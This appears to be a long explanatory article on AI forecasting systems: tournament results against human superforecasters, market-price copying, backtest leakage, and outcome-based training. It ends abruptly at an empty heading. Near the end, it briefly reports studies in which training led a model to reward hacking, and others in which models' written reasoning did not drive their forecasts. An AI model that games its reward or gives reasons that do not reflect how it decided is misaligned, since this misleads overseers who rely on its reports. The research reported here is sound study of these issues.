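GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot tournament. Its maker told Metaculus that the bot runs several research processes at once, including a news service, two Perplexity search products and a web search by GPT-5. It also takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve the question and passes them to a model. The bot then asks models for forecasts, checks that the answers follow the site's rules, and combines the results of several runs. Nobody has tested which of these steps account for its success.

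Metaculus also enters simple bots of its own, each with a news service, a single model and a fixed prompt. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes", and reminds it that the world usually changes slowly. These bots placed in the top ten in every season before spring 2026, and one won in early 2025. In spring 2026 none placed in the top ten, and only one reached the top 20. Metaculus estimates from the fall 2025 results that a good program around the model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

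A simple forecasting system can match an elaborate one. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes two systems that tied for second place on ForecastBench in early 2026. xAI gave its model Grok the question and standard search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. The forecasting company Cassi had its system write sub-questions, search for each one, filter the results by date and relevance, and collect forecasts from two models. Another model then read their reasoning and made the final forecast.

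Many bot makers also adjust their bots' probabilities, for example by capping them at 97%. Under Metaculus' scoring, lowering a 99.9% forecast to 97% reduces the score by about 3 points when the bot is right and raises it by about 340 when it is wrong, so the cap improves the average score if the bot is wrong more than about once in 116 such forecasts. Bots do make errors like this, for instance by misreading a unit or treating an open question as settled. If a bot is wrong that often, the cap corrects overconfidence rather than hedging an accurate forecast. In Metaculus' fall 2025 survey, prize winners who capped their forecasts tended to score higher than winners who did not (a correlation of 0.48).

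The opposite adjustment makes forecasts more extreme. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that models' forecasts are too close to 50%, with perhaps 60% given where 85% would be right. They suspect that this tendency comes from training on human ratings. They correct it with Platt scaling, which passes every forecast through the same fitted curve. If the curve squares the odds, for example, 60% becomes 69%, 90% becomes 98.8% and 50% stays the same. The correction adds no new information, so if it improves the score, the original forecasts were less extreme than the model's evidence supported. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it doesn't use such a correction because current models are already broadly well calibrated. The tendency may therefore be fading, or it may depend on the system.

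### The results so far

The table shows the bot team's score against the Pros in each FutureEval season with a comparison. The first five rows come from Metaculus and the last from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The range for summer is calculated from Wilson's p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
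| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

Through mid-2025 the bots showed no sign of catching up. The gap then almost closed within a year. Neither of the 2026 scores is statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.247 in a one-sided test for spring and 0.935 in a two-sided test for summer), but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one, but it is weaker evidence of a tie because its uncertainty range is wider. Judging by how much the scores varied in spring, Metaculus would need about 800 questions to detect a true Pro lead of 1.25 points.

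Two groups can also have nearly equal average scores but perform differently on individual questions. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

On ForecastBench, the best model trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 Brier points in October 2025 and by 0.017 early in 2026, when Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that the two would draw level around November. Ahead of that projection, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-values, which measure how often chance would produce a gap like the one observed if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14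 for one from Google DeepMind. The evidence for parity is therefore noticeably better for Cassi's system than for the others. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no identified entrant had done before. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to anyone, with about 50 or 60 questions a season. A bot from the company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 cup, the first time a bot had reached the top ten, and fourth in the fall cup. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. He works with Preseen, but he calls these contests closer to exhibition matches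 than to rigorous comparisons. The fall 2026 cup runs until 1 January 2027.

### Who the humans are

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the parity report within weeks. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that AI systems improve every month, while ForecastBench's human forecasts were collected once, in July 2024. The AI systems and the humans have answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, which becomes less reliable with time.

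The Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness as a caveat and plans a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. FutureEval avoids the problem because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same months. In July, Good Judgment cited FutureEval to support its own position, saying that the Pros had led every season by a large margin. The latest comparison published by then was from mid-2025. The spring 2026 result, which Metaculus published in September, does not support that claim.

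Good Judgment's other complaint is that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. In research from the IARPA tournament, teams that discussed their forecasts consistently did better than individuals. The company says about eight superforecasters answered each ForecastBench question, compared with 16 or more in even a small paid project. A new round run the same way would address the complaint about age but not this one.

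A reader of Bastani and colleagues' 2025 update thought the comparison was instead unfair to the model, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This objection is somewhat weaker now that leading entries such as Cassi's combine many forecasts before submitting one.

FutureEval's results depend on whether bots and Pros are compared individually or as teams. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 or better. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. By summer only four did, Wilson reports. The best Pros therefore remain ahead of the best bots individually, although the two teams are nearly level. Adding more bots to a team doesn't help indefinitely. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because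 the weaker bots pulled the median away from the better forecasts.

The Pros may also use language models, in which case FutureEval compares bots with people who have AI help. That comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to hire a forecaster, but it provides little evidence of how well people would do unaided.

Good Judgment has an interest in showing that human forecasters are still worth paying for, and companies such as Preseen, Mantic and Cassi have the opposite interest. Readers can check both sides' factual claims against the published scores, and the claims above mostly hold up, but the two sides disagree about which contest should count.

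### Copying the market

Every market question on ForecastBench comes with the market price or the site's crowd forecast, recorded ten days before forecasts are due. An entrant can submit that number as its own forecast, and the older model GPT-4.5 came close to doing so. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* repeats the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

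In August 2026 Dominus calculated that an entrant that always submitted the displayed price would score 70.93 out of 100 on the Brier Index. Dominus calls this score the copier line. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were on or below it.

The institute's own baseline models, which have no search tools, each answered the same questions with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. On average, the models would have scored higher still by repeating the price unchanged.

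Copying the market price can't explain the top scores, however. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, while even an entrant that submitted the latest price on the day forecasts were due would have scored only 72.26. The superforecasters also saw the displayed price, and their written reasons show that they used it. One wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

Using a market price is sensible forecasting. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and has a model reconsider when the two differ widely, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. This is fine for a client who only wants an accurate number. It becomes a problem when somebody reads the score as evidence of independent judgement, or wants forecasts on questions that have no market.

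The important measure is then how much information a system adds to the market price, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from the company Vaticinus Research, examined 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that leading models added close to nothing, with no improvement over two years. In the only round with human data, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. Alur and colleagues tested a system with extensive search on 1,610 market questions. It was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than using the market alone, so the system must have added some information. Good search tools may explain the difference between these results, by letting a model find information that the price doesn't yet reflect.

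Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. The AI matched the market and relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% for a time. The AI's lower probability made it less accurate than the superforecasters. But a 100% forecast receives the worst possible score if it is wrong, and one correct forecast can't show that such confidence was justified.

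FutureEval hides the Pros' forecasts, but a bot can still look for similar questions elsewhere. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of spring 2026 bot makers, found that bots that did this tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.34 across 41 bots). The survey tested so many features that a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Luck among hundreds of entrants

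If hundreds of equally good forecasters enter a contest, luck decides who comes first. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the displayed market price. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse than the price and none was reliably better. Without that allowance, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the price. Another 88 entries could not be distinguished from it. If none of these 90 had an edge, about two would still have appeared to beat the price by luck.

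Dominus argues that the two results should be read without the allowance, because other people had singled out both forecasters three weeks before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's system because it was leading, and most of the forecasts that had put it there were also in Dominus' data, so any luck that helped it lead in July was still part of its score in August.

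Early rankings can also shift quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three had fallen below them as more questions resolved. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that board, which is harder to attribute to a few lucky outcomes.

The Metaculus Cup ranks entrants by total score, so someone who answers only a handful of questions can't place high. One of Metaculus' simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and among them it was also 33rd, which is below the middle. According to Metaculus, the same thing happened in both cups of 2025. The bot's place in the top 3% in 2026 mostly reflects that it answered every question.

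Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concluded from the spring and summer cups that people and AI were statistically tied. Cassi, Mantic and Preseen all placed in the top six of FutureEval's spring bot tournament. Preseen also came third in the spring cup, Cassi and Mantic came fourth and fifth in the summer cup in August, and Cassi led ForecastBench. Luck could easily explain any one of these results but is unlikely to explain them all.

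### Why a backtest is weaker than a live forecast

Live tournaments are slow, so developers often run a backtest instead. They ask the model to forecast questions that have already resolved, as if the date were earlier, and score the answers the same day. The danger is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model before it forecasts.

Leakage can come from the model's training text. A model trained on news from 2025 may reproduce the result of a 2024 election instead of forecasting it. Instructing the model to ignore later information doesn't solve this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably identify which information dates from after the forecast's cutoff. The paper proposes splitting the model's reasoning into individual claims, dating each one, and using only those from before the cutoff in the forecast.

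Search engines also leak information about later events, even with a date filter. Paleka and colleagues searched for material from before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and received an article about how the Electoral College works. The search engine ranked the article highly for that query only because of what happened later, so the ranking hinted at the attack even though the text did not. Web pages can also keep an old date after someone updates the text.

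A question's inclusion in a test can reveal its answer. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects resolved questions, and one of them is whether an event will happen before 2030. The answer must be yes, because the question could only have resolved by 2026 if the event had already happened. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

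Alur and colleagues ran what is probably the most careful backtest of this kind, on AIA Forecaster, a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents, each a copy of a model with search tools, research the question independently and decide what to look up next. A supervising model reads their reasoning, finds where they disagree and runs more searches to settle the disagreements. When the researchers asked a model only to combine the forecasts, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average. The system's last step is the Platt scaling described above.

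On two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, the system had a Brier score of 0.108 and the superforecasters had 0.111. The researchers concluded that the system's performance was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. They also built a detector for leaked information. According to Metaculus, it flagged 1.65% of search results.

Even so few leaks could matter, because the gap between the two scores is only 0.003. Leaks would account for the whole gap if they turned 3% of the system's forecasts from average to perfect. Each forecast also draws on many search results. If each used 20, and leaks were spread at random, 28% of forecasts would include at least one leak. Most leaked pages probably reveal little, so the true effect may be small, but the backtest alone can't establish parity.

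Alur and colleagues recognised that leakage might have affected their backtest, and also ran the system live on 64 open markets in August 2025, where the outcomes could not have leaked. Its Brier score of 0.1002 was close to the market's, but the live test was smaller than the backtest and had too few questions to tell the two forecasters apart. No superforecasters took part.

In 2024, a system by Phan and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Metaculus notes that the system was ahead only after its developers applied Platt scaling to its forecasts but not to the crowd's. Without the scaling, it scored 0.0999. Another researcher tried the system on different questions and could not reproduce the result.

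Backtests remain useful for development. Mantic uses them to choose between designs, and its bot has since done well in live contests. If leakage helps two versions of a system about equally, comparing them can still be informative. But leakage would give a system an unfair advantage over people, who made their forecasts before the outcome existed.

### What a good tournament score leaves open

By late 2026, live results suggested that the best AI systems forecast about as well as teams of skilled people. The evidence comes mostly from short-range questions with clear criteria that somebody else had written. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled. ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, while Good Judgment reports that most of its clients want a range of outcomes and the reasoning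 behind it.

Conditional questions are closer to what a decision-maker needs. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on them in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully grasp the task. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions and would catch up gradually. The institute is preparing a new test. ForecastBench's original design included pairs of questions, and a forecast that two events will both happen implies a conditional probability. But the superforecasters never answered the pairs, so there is no human score to compare with. It is even less certain whether any of this skill extends to causal questions, which never resolve directly.

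Forecasting the progress of AI itself may be another weak spot. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these famous mathematical problems in 2000. In November an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which lists the announcement, notes that the proof comes with formalised arguments, which a computer can check. The forecast still resolves yes only if the wording of the question counts a correct proof found jointly with a person, and it could resolve no if the question required an AI to work entirely alone or the institute to award the prize within the year.

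In that case the forecast of 5% has a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1, and a log score of 3.00. A forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

One bad score doesn't show that a forecast was unreasonable unless the forecast was 0%, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. If a forecaster gives 5% to 20 events and exactly one occurs, the average Brier score is 0.0475, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect.

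The miss is still evidence against the 5% forecasts, because someone who gave the proof a 50% chance had assigned ten times as much probability to what happened. A reader who had thought the 5% figure ten times as credible as the 50% one should now consider them equally credible.

A run of misses in the same direction would be much stronger evidence. Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI every year, and he links to a long list of examples, although some experts doubt there is a special problem. A list of failures leaves out the forecasts that turned out well. The misses also aren't independent, since one unexpectedly fast year can cause a dozen of them. A fair test would take every forecast about AI that the same people made over several years, including those that were too high, and check how often the events they gave a 5% chance happened.

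## Training models on resolved events

Developers can also use resolved questions to train a model. The outcome serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning. Models trained this way get better scores, but the improvement can come from learning more about particular events or from learning how often events of that kind happen.

### One update, step by step

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on yes-or-no questions they generated from a news archive frozen at a cutoff date. During training, the model received only articles from before that date. Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded the outcomes from later news. All the events resolved after Qwen3-32B's original training text ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

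The training method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, each time writing some reasoning and then a probability. The forecasts differ because the model generates its text partly at random. A program scores each forecast against the outcome and subtracts the group's average score. The update then makes the text of above-average forecasts more likely and the text of below-average forecasts less likely.

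Suppose the model gives four forecasts of an event, and the event happens. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better.

| Forecast | Reward | Reward minus the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.160 | −0.085 |
| 70% | −0.090 | −0.015 |
| 80% | −0.040 | +0.035 |
| 90% | −0.010 | +0.065 |

The update favours the 80% and 90% forecasts, along with the reasoning that led to them. If the event really had a 70% chance, this pushes the model in the wrong direction. But three in ten such events don't happen, and then the 60% forecast scores 0.215 better than the average and the 90% forecast scores 0.235 worse. Over many such events, the 70% forecast gains the most on average. Because any single update can push the model the wrong way, the method needs thousands of different questions to work.

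### Why dividing by the spread spoils the score

After subtracting the average, the original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far apart they are. This puts every group on the same scale, but it breaks the guarantee that a proper scoring rule provides.

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.057 when the event happens and 0.168 when it doesn't. The rewards for confident forecasts vary much less when the forecasts are right than when they are wrong, because the right ones all score well. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore roughly triples the weight of events that happen relative to those that don't. The table shows the average push on each forecast over many events with a 70% chance of happening.

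| Forecast | Average push, no division | Average push, with division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.025 | +0.38 |

With the division, the strongest push goes to 90%. The problem then reinforces itself, because the two standard deviations move further apart as the forecasts become more confident.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed this with two experiments that used the log score as the reward. The first simulated 20 categories of event, each with its own true frequency. With the division, the forecasts ended up at the most extreme values allowed: 1% for every category with a true frequency below 50%, and 99% for every category above it. In the second, they trained the small model Qwen3-4B on laboratory results to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a cell.

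| Experiment and method | Calibration error (ECE) | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, with division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Simulation, no division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Genes, with division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Genes, no division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO and RLOO, two other common training algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

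Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, proved a more general result that also covers questions with more than two possible outcomes. Let *q* be the probability that the model's evidence supports for an outcome, and *σ* the standard deviation of the model's scores when that outcome occurs. With the division, training pushes the model towards a probability proportional to

*q* / (*σ* + *ε*),

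where *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, 0.7/0.057 is 12.3 and 0.3/0.168 is 1.8, so the model trains as if the event had an 87% chance. The target is correct only if *σ* is the same for every outcome. The proof assumes very large groups of forecasts that all rest on the same evidence.

The distortion does not always cause overconfidence. If the model's four forecasts for the same event had been 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the formula would give a target of 44%, which is on the wrong side of 50%. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, however, the division did make forecasts too extreme. It worsened both the Brier score and the log score, whichever was used as the reward, and again left accuracy about the same.

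A lower limit on probabilities can also make a reward improper. Ye and colleagues show that if a program scores every probability below 0.1% as though it were 0.1%, a model gets a slightly better expected log score by reporting 0% for an outcome with a 0.05% chance. This matters only for very rare events, but an evaluator might choose the log score specifically for such events.

### How much of the gain is knowledge?

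*Future-as-Label* left out the division and trained a model on 5,120 questions, with four forecasts for each and the log score as the reward. It then tested the model on 500 questions generated in the same way and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus. The model's Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 on the generated questions and from 0.247 to 0.179 on the Metaculus questions. The model also beat one from the same family that had seven times as many parameters but was used without this training.

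Both starting scores were barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. The paper reports neither how many of the test events happened nor any measure of discrimination. A constant forecast would have matched the trained model's score of 0.198 if 27% of the events had happened, and its score of 0.179 if 23% had. The model may therefore have learned little more than that most events in such questions don't happen.

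Turtel and colleagues compared scoring rules by training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B five times from the same starting point on 7,076 questions, each time with a different proper scoring rule. They held back 965 questions for testing. The model received summaries of news articles from before the cutoff and did not search for anything itself. It made eight forecasts per question, and the researchers did not divide by the standard deviation. The five rules were the Brier, log and spherical scores and two "beta" scores, one giving most weight to errors at low probabilities and the other to errors near 50%.

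The last three columns of the table show how much of the original model's Brier score each version removed by reducing bias, reducing noise and using more information. The estimates come from Satopää and colleagues' model of forecasting errors.

| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
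| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

Every version improved on the original by more than luck in the choice of test questions would explain. With the Brier reward, for example, the score fell by 0.021 (95% range 0.012 to 0.031). Correcting bias was the largest part of the gain under every rule. Added information made up 13% of the estimated gain with the log reward and 37% with the Brier reward. Its share was highest, at 63%, with the beta score that focuses on 50%, but that version improved the least overall.

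Correcting the original model's forecasts, without further training, could have produced a large part of this gain. An evaluator can sort the forecasts into ten bins and shift those in each bin to match how often the events happened. With a calibration error of 0.110, this would have lowered the Brier score on the test questions by at least 0.110², or 0.012, which is more than half of the 0.021 gain. The benefit on new questions would be slightly smaller, because the evaluator would have to work out the shifts from other questions. In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call for comparing training with this sort of external correction on the same data and budget. They cite a study in which such a correction did better than training a model to forecast.

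The improvement in discrimination is small and depends partly on chance differences between training runs. The table reports one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the Brier reward, the AUC was 0.733, 0.733 and 0.752. The average over three runs was 0.740 for both the Brier and log rewards, compared with 0.725 for the original model.

The repeated runs confirmed that the Brier reward added more information, while the log reward left less bias and noise. This suggests that the Brier-trained model benefits more from averaging, which removes noise. Taking the median of five forecasts raised the Brier-trained model's AUC from 0.751 to 0.771 and the log-trained model's from 0.741 to 0.752.

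All of these results come from one model and one set of news questions. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software built the dataset. *Future-as-Label* has four authors, all of whom also work there. The company benefits if this kind of training looks effective.

### Evidence not found and evidence badly weighed

Ye and colleagues trained their system, AlphaBet, to look for evidence as well as weigh it. A model that is given its articles can learn only how to weigh them. AlphaBet is based on the open model GLM-4.5-Air, which can search a news archive, read articles and run calculations. It forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome, using only articles published by that date, and each forecast receives its own Brier reward. The events come from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which replays resolved Polymarket questions date by date.

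They divide the model's error into two gaps. The information gap is the loss from missing evidence that was in the archive. The reporting gap is the loss from stating the wrong probability given the evidence the model did find. Suppose that for a set of events, the articles a model finds support a probability of 60%, but the model reports 90%. The full archive would have supported 80% for half of the events and 40% for the other half. Both figures are 20 points from 60%, so the information gap is 0.20², or 0.04. The model's report is 30 points from 60%, so the reporting gap is 0.30², or 0.09. Together, the gaps make the model's expected Brier score 0.13 worse than that of a perfect forecaster with the whole archive.

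The researchers trained on 1,028 events and tested on later ones from March to May 2026. Many questions had more than two options, so their Brier score sums the squared errors across all options and can reach 2. The second test, FutureX, is a separate benchmark of questions about future events.

| Forecaster | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy | Brier score, FutureX | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
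| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| Original GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

The first row shows that the original model did little better than a uniform guess. Its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo was only 0.040 better, and its log score was practically the same. After training, the model's Brier score was 0.145 better than the uniform guess. Training must have done more than make the model cautious, because spreading probability evenly over the options could not have raised accuracy by nine points.

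AlphaBet was still well behind the market. Judging by their log scores, the original model typically gave the actual outcome about 48% as much probability as the market did, and the trained model about 67%. None of the agents that *Forecast-Dojo* evaluated beat the market's past forecasts either.

Nobody can observe the two gaps directly, so Ye and colleagues estimated them by swapping evidence between models. They saved the articles that the original and trained models had found, then asked four models to forecast from each set without searching. The table gives the Brier scores of these forecasts.

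| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles the original found | Articles AlphaBet found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| Original GLM-4.5-Air | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every model did better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016, so the trained model had become better at finding useful evidence. Given the same articles, AlphaBet beat the original model by 0.058 to 0.060, so the gain from better reporting was about four times as large.

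More than half of that reporting gain, 0.035, appeared even when the models had no articles. In this condition, the original model scored 0.801, worse than a uniform guess, while AlphaBet scored 0.765, about the same as one. Most likely, the original model made confident guesses without good grounds, and training taught it to stop. This improves how accurately the model expresses uncertainty but adds no knowledge of events. Roughly half of the total 0.074 improvement in this test came from dropping unfounded confidence, a third from weighing articles better and a fifth from finding better ones.

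Using several dates per event helped most with forecasts made long before the outcome. The Brier score improved by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The version with several dates also had almost four times as many training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

Training on a fixed set of articles can make a model worse at research. Ye and colleagues retrained GLM-4.5-Air with the method of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which supplies the articles in advance. When they let the retrained model search, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the original. Its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo was 0.765, close to that of a uniform guess, though its score on FutureX improved from 0.612 to 0.583. Ye and colleagues reproduced this competing method themselves, so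 its developers might have got better results.

### A winning score that is worse than always answering 50%

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to search for its own evidence, using 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. They report that on 265 test questions it scored better than four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and cost about 5% as much to run as Opus. The trained model scored 0.254 and Opus 0.256 (lower is better).

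These numbers are "soft-Brier" scores, which count a missing forecast as a forecast of 50%, scoring 0.25. A program that always answered 50%, or never answered, would therefore beat every model in the comparison. The market prices, which the models could not see, scored about 0.189, so better forecasts were possible. The paper emphasises the 104 questions on which the market was least certain, because the trained model led Opus by more there, scoring 0.274 to Opus's 0.281. Both scores are again worse than 0.25, and the market scored 0.232.

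The paper gives no margin of error for the gap between 0.254 and 0.256. Over 265 questions, a gap of 0.002 adds up to about 0.53, which a single question could account for. If one model gives 30% to an event that doesn't happen and another gives 80%, their Brier scores on that question differ by 0.55. The result therefore doesn't show that the trained model forecasts better than Opus. It suggests that a small model can match a much more expensive one on this test, though neither did well.

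After training, the model submitted forecasts for nearly all questions, up from 79%. The reward explains this, because submitting nothing earned 0.55, while a forecast of 50% earned 0.75 whatever the outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, but the first figure excludes the 21% of questions that the original model did not answer. Attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, since the trained model repeats fewer failed searches.

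One of their published examples shows how uneven the trained model's research still was. The question, with a cutoff of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and lowered its probability to 8%. It then found an April 2026 article about current negotiations and raised the probability to 75%. Finally, it took into account that the criteria required Trump to attend in person, and submitted 20%. Opus submitted 35%, and the market probability was 11%. The question resolved to "no".

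### Retreat to the base rate

Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding only outcomes may, in some set-ups, encourage a model to answer with the base rate. The base rate is easy to learn because every training question carries some information about it, whereas a fact about Indian banking helps with only a few. If a model always answered with the base rate, its calibration would improve while its AUC fell towards 0.5.

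In the comparison of scoring rules, training did not make the models forecast the base rate for every question. The AUC rose slightly in every version, and the best models' Brier score of 0.165 was well below the 0.204 of a constant forecast at the base rate. A partial shift toward the base rate is harder to rule out, because the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did, and most of the estimated gain came from less bias.

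Lowering forecasts that were too high corrects a real error on these questions, where little more than a quarter of the events happen, but it would make forecasts worse on questions where half the events happen. The base rate depends heavily on how people or programs write the questions, so a model may partly be learning the question writer's habits. Training on questions with one base rate and evaluating on questions with a very different one would be a good test of this. Turtel and colleagues' test set came from the same process as their training set, so it could not reveal this problem.

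Outcome training can also make a model hedge too little. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% if training continues for too long, and recommends stopping early. It adds that extreme forecasts probably mean the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Afifi and colleagues' model also hedged too little, after only 33 updates. Its score was worse than 0.25, so moving all its forecasts some way towards 50% would have improved the score.

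### Reasons that fit the outcome

GRPO rewards the reasoning and the probability together. In the example with four forecasts, the text that led to 90% gets the largest boost when the event happens, even if its argument was poor. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, so rewards based only on outcomes may reinforce shortcuts. It discusses adding rewards for the research process, based on written criteria. These give quicker feedback, but somebody has to decide what good forecasting research looks like, and a model can learn to satisfy the criteria without forecasting better.

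Xu and colleagues worry that if training repeatedly rewards text that matches the outcome, the model may learn to argue for a conclusion instead of weighing the evidence. They cite *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which examined a model's internal numbers while it worked and found that many forecasts were largely fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. This suggests that the written reasons often don't determine the probability, but it doesn't show that outcome training causes the problem.

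*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can earn the reward without useful reasoning. It describes training a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Reinforcement learning alone led to consistent reward hacking and unfinished reasoning, so the researchers first trained the model on examples of complete arguments. This teaches the model the style of a scientific argument but doesn't guarantee that the argument produces the answer.

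Choosing a proper score may not solve this. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tested a small model on predicting how people's answers would be distributed on questions where they disagree. Rewarding the reasoning with a proper score instead of a simpler one made no robust difference, but the proper score did matter for training the probabilities themselves.

### Effects outside forecasting

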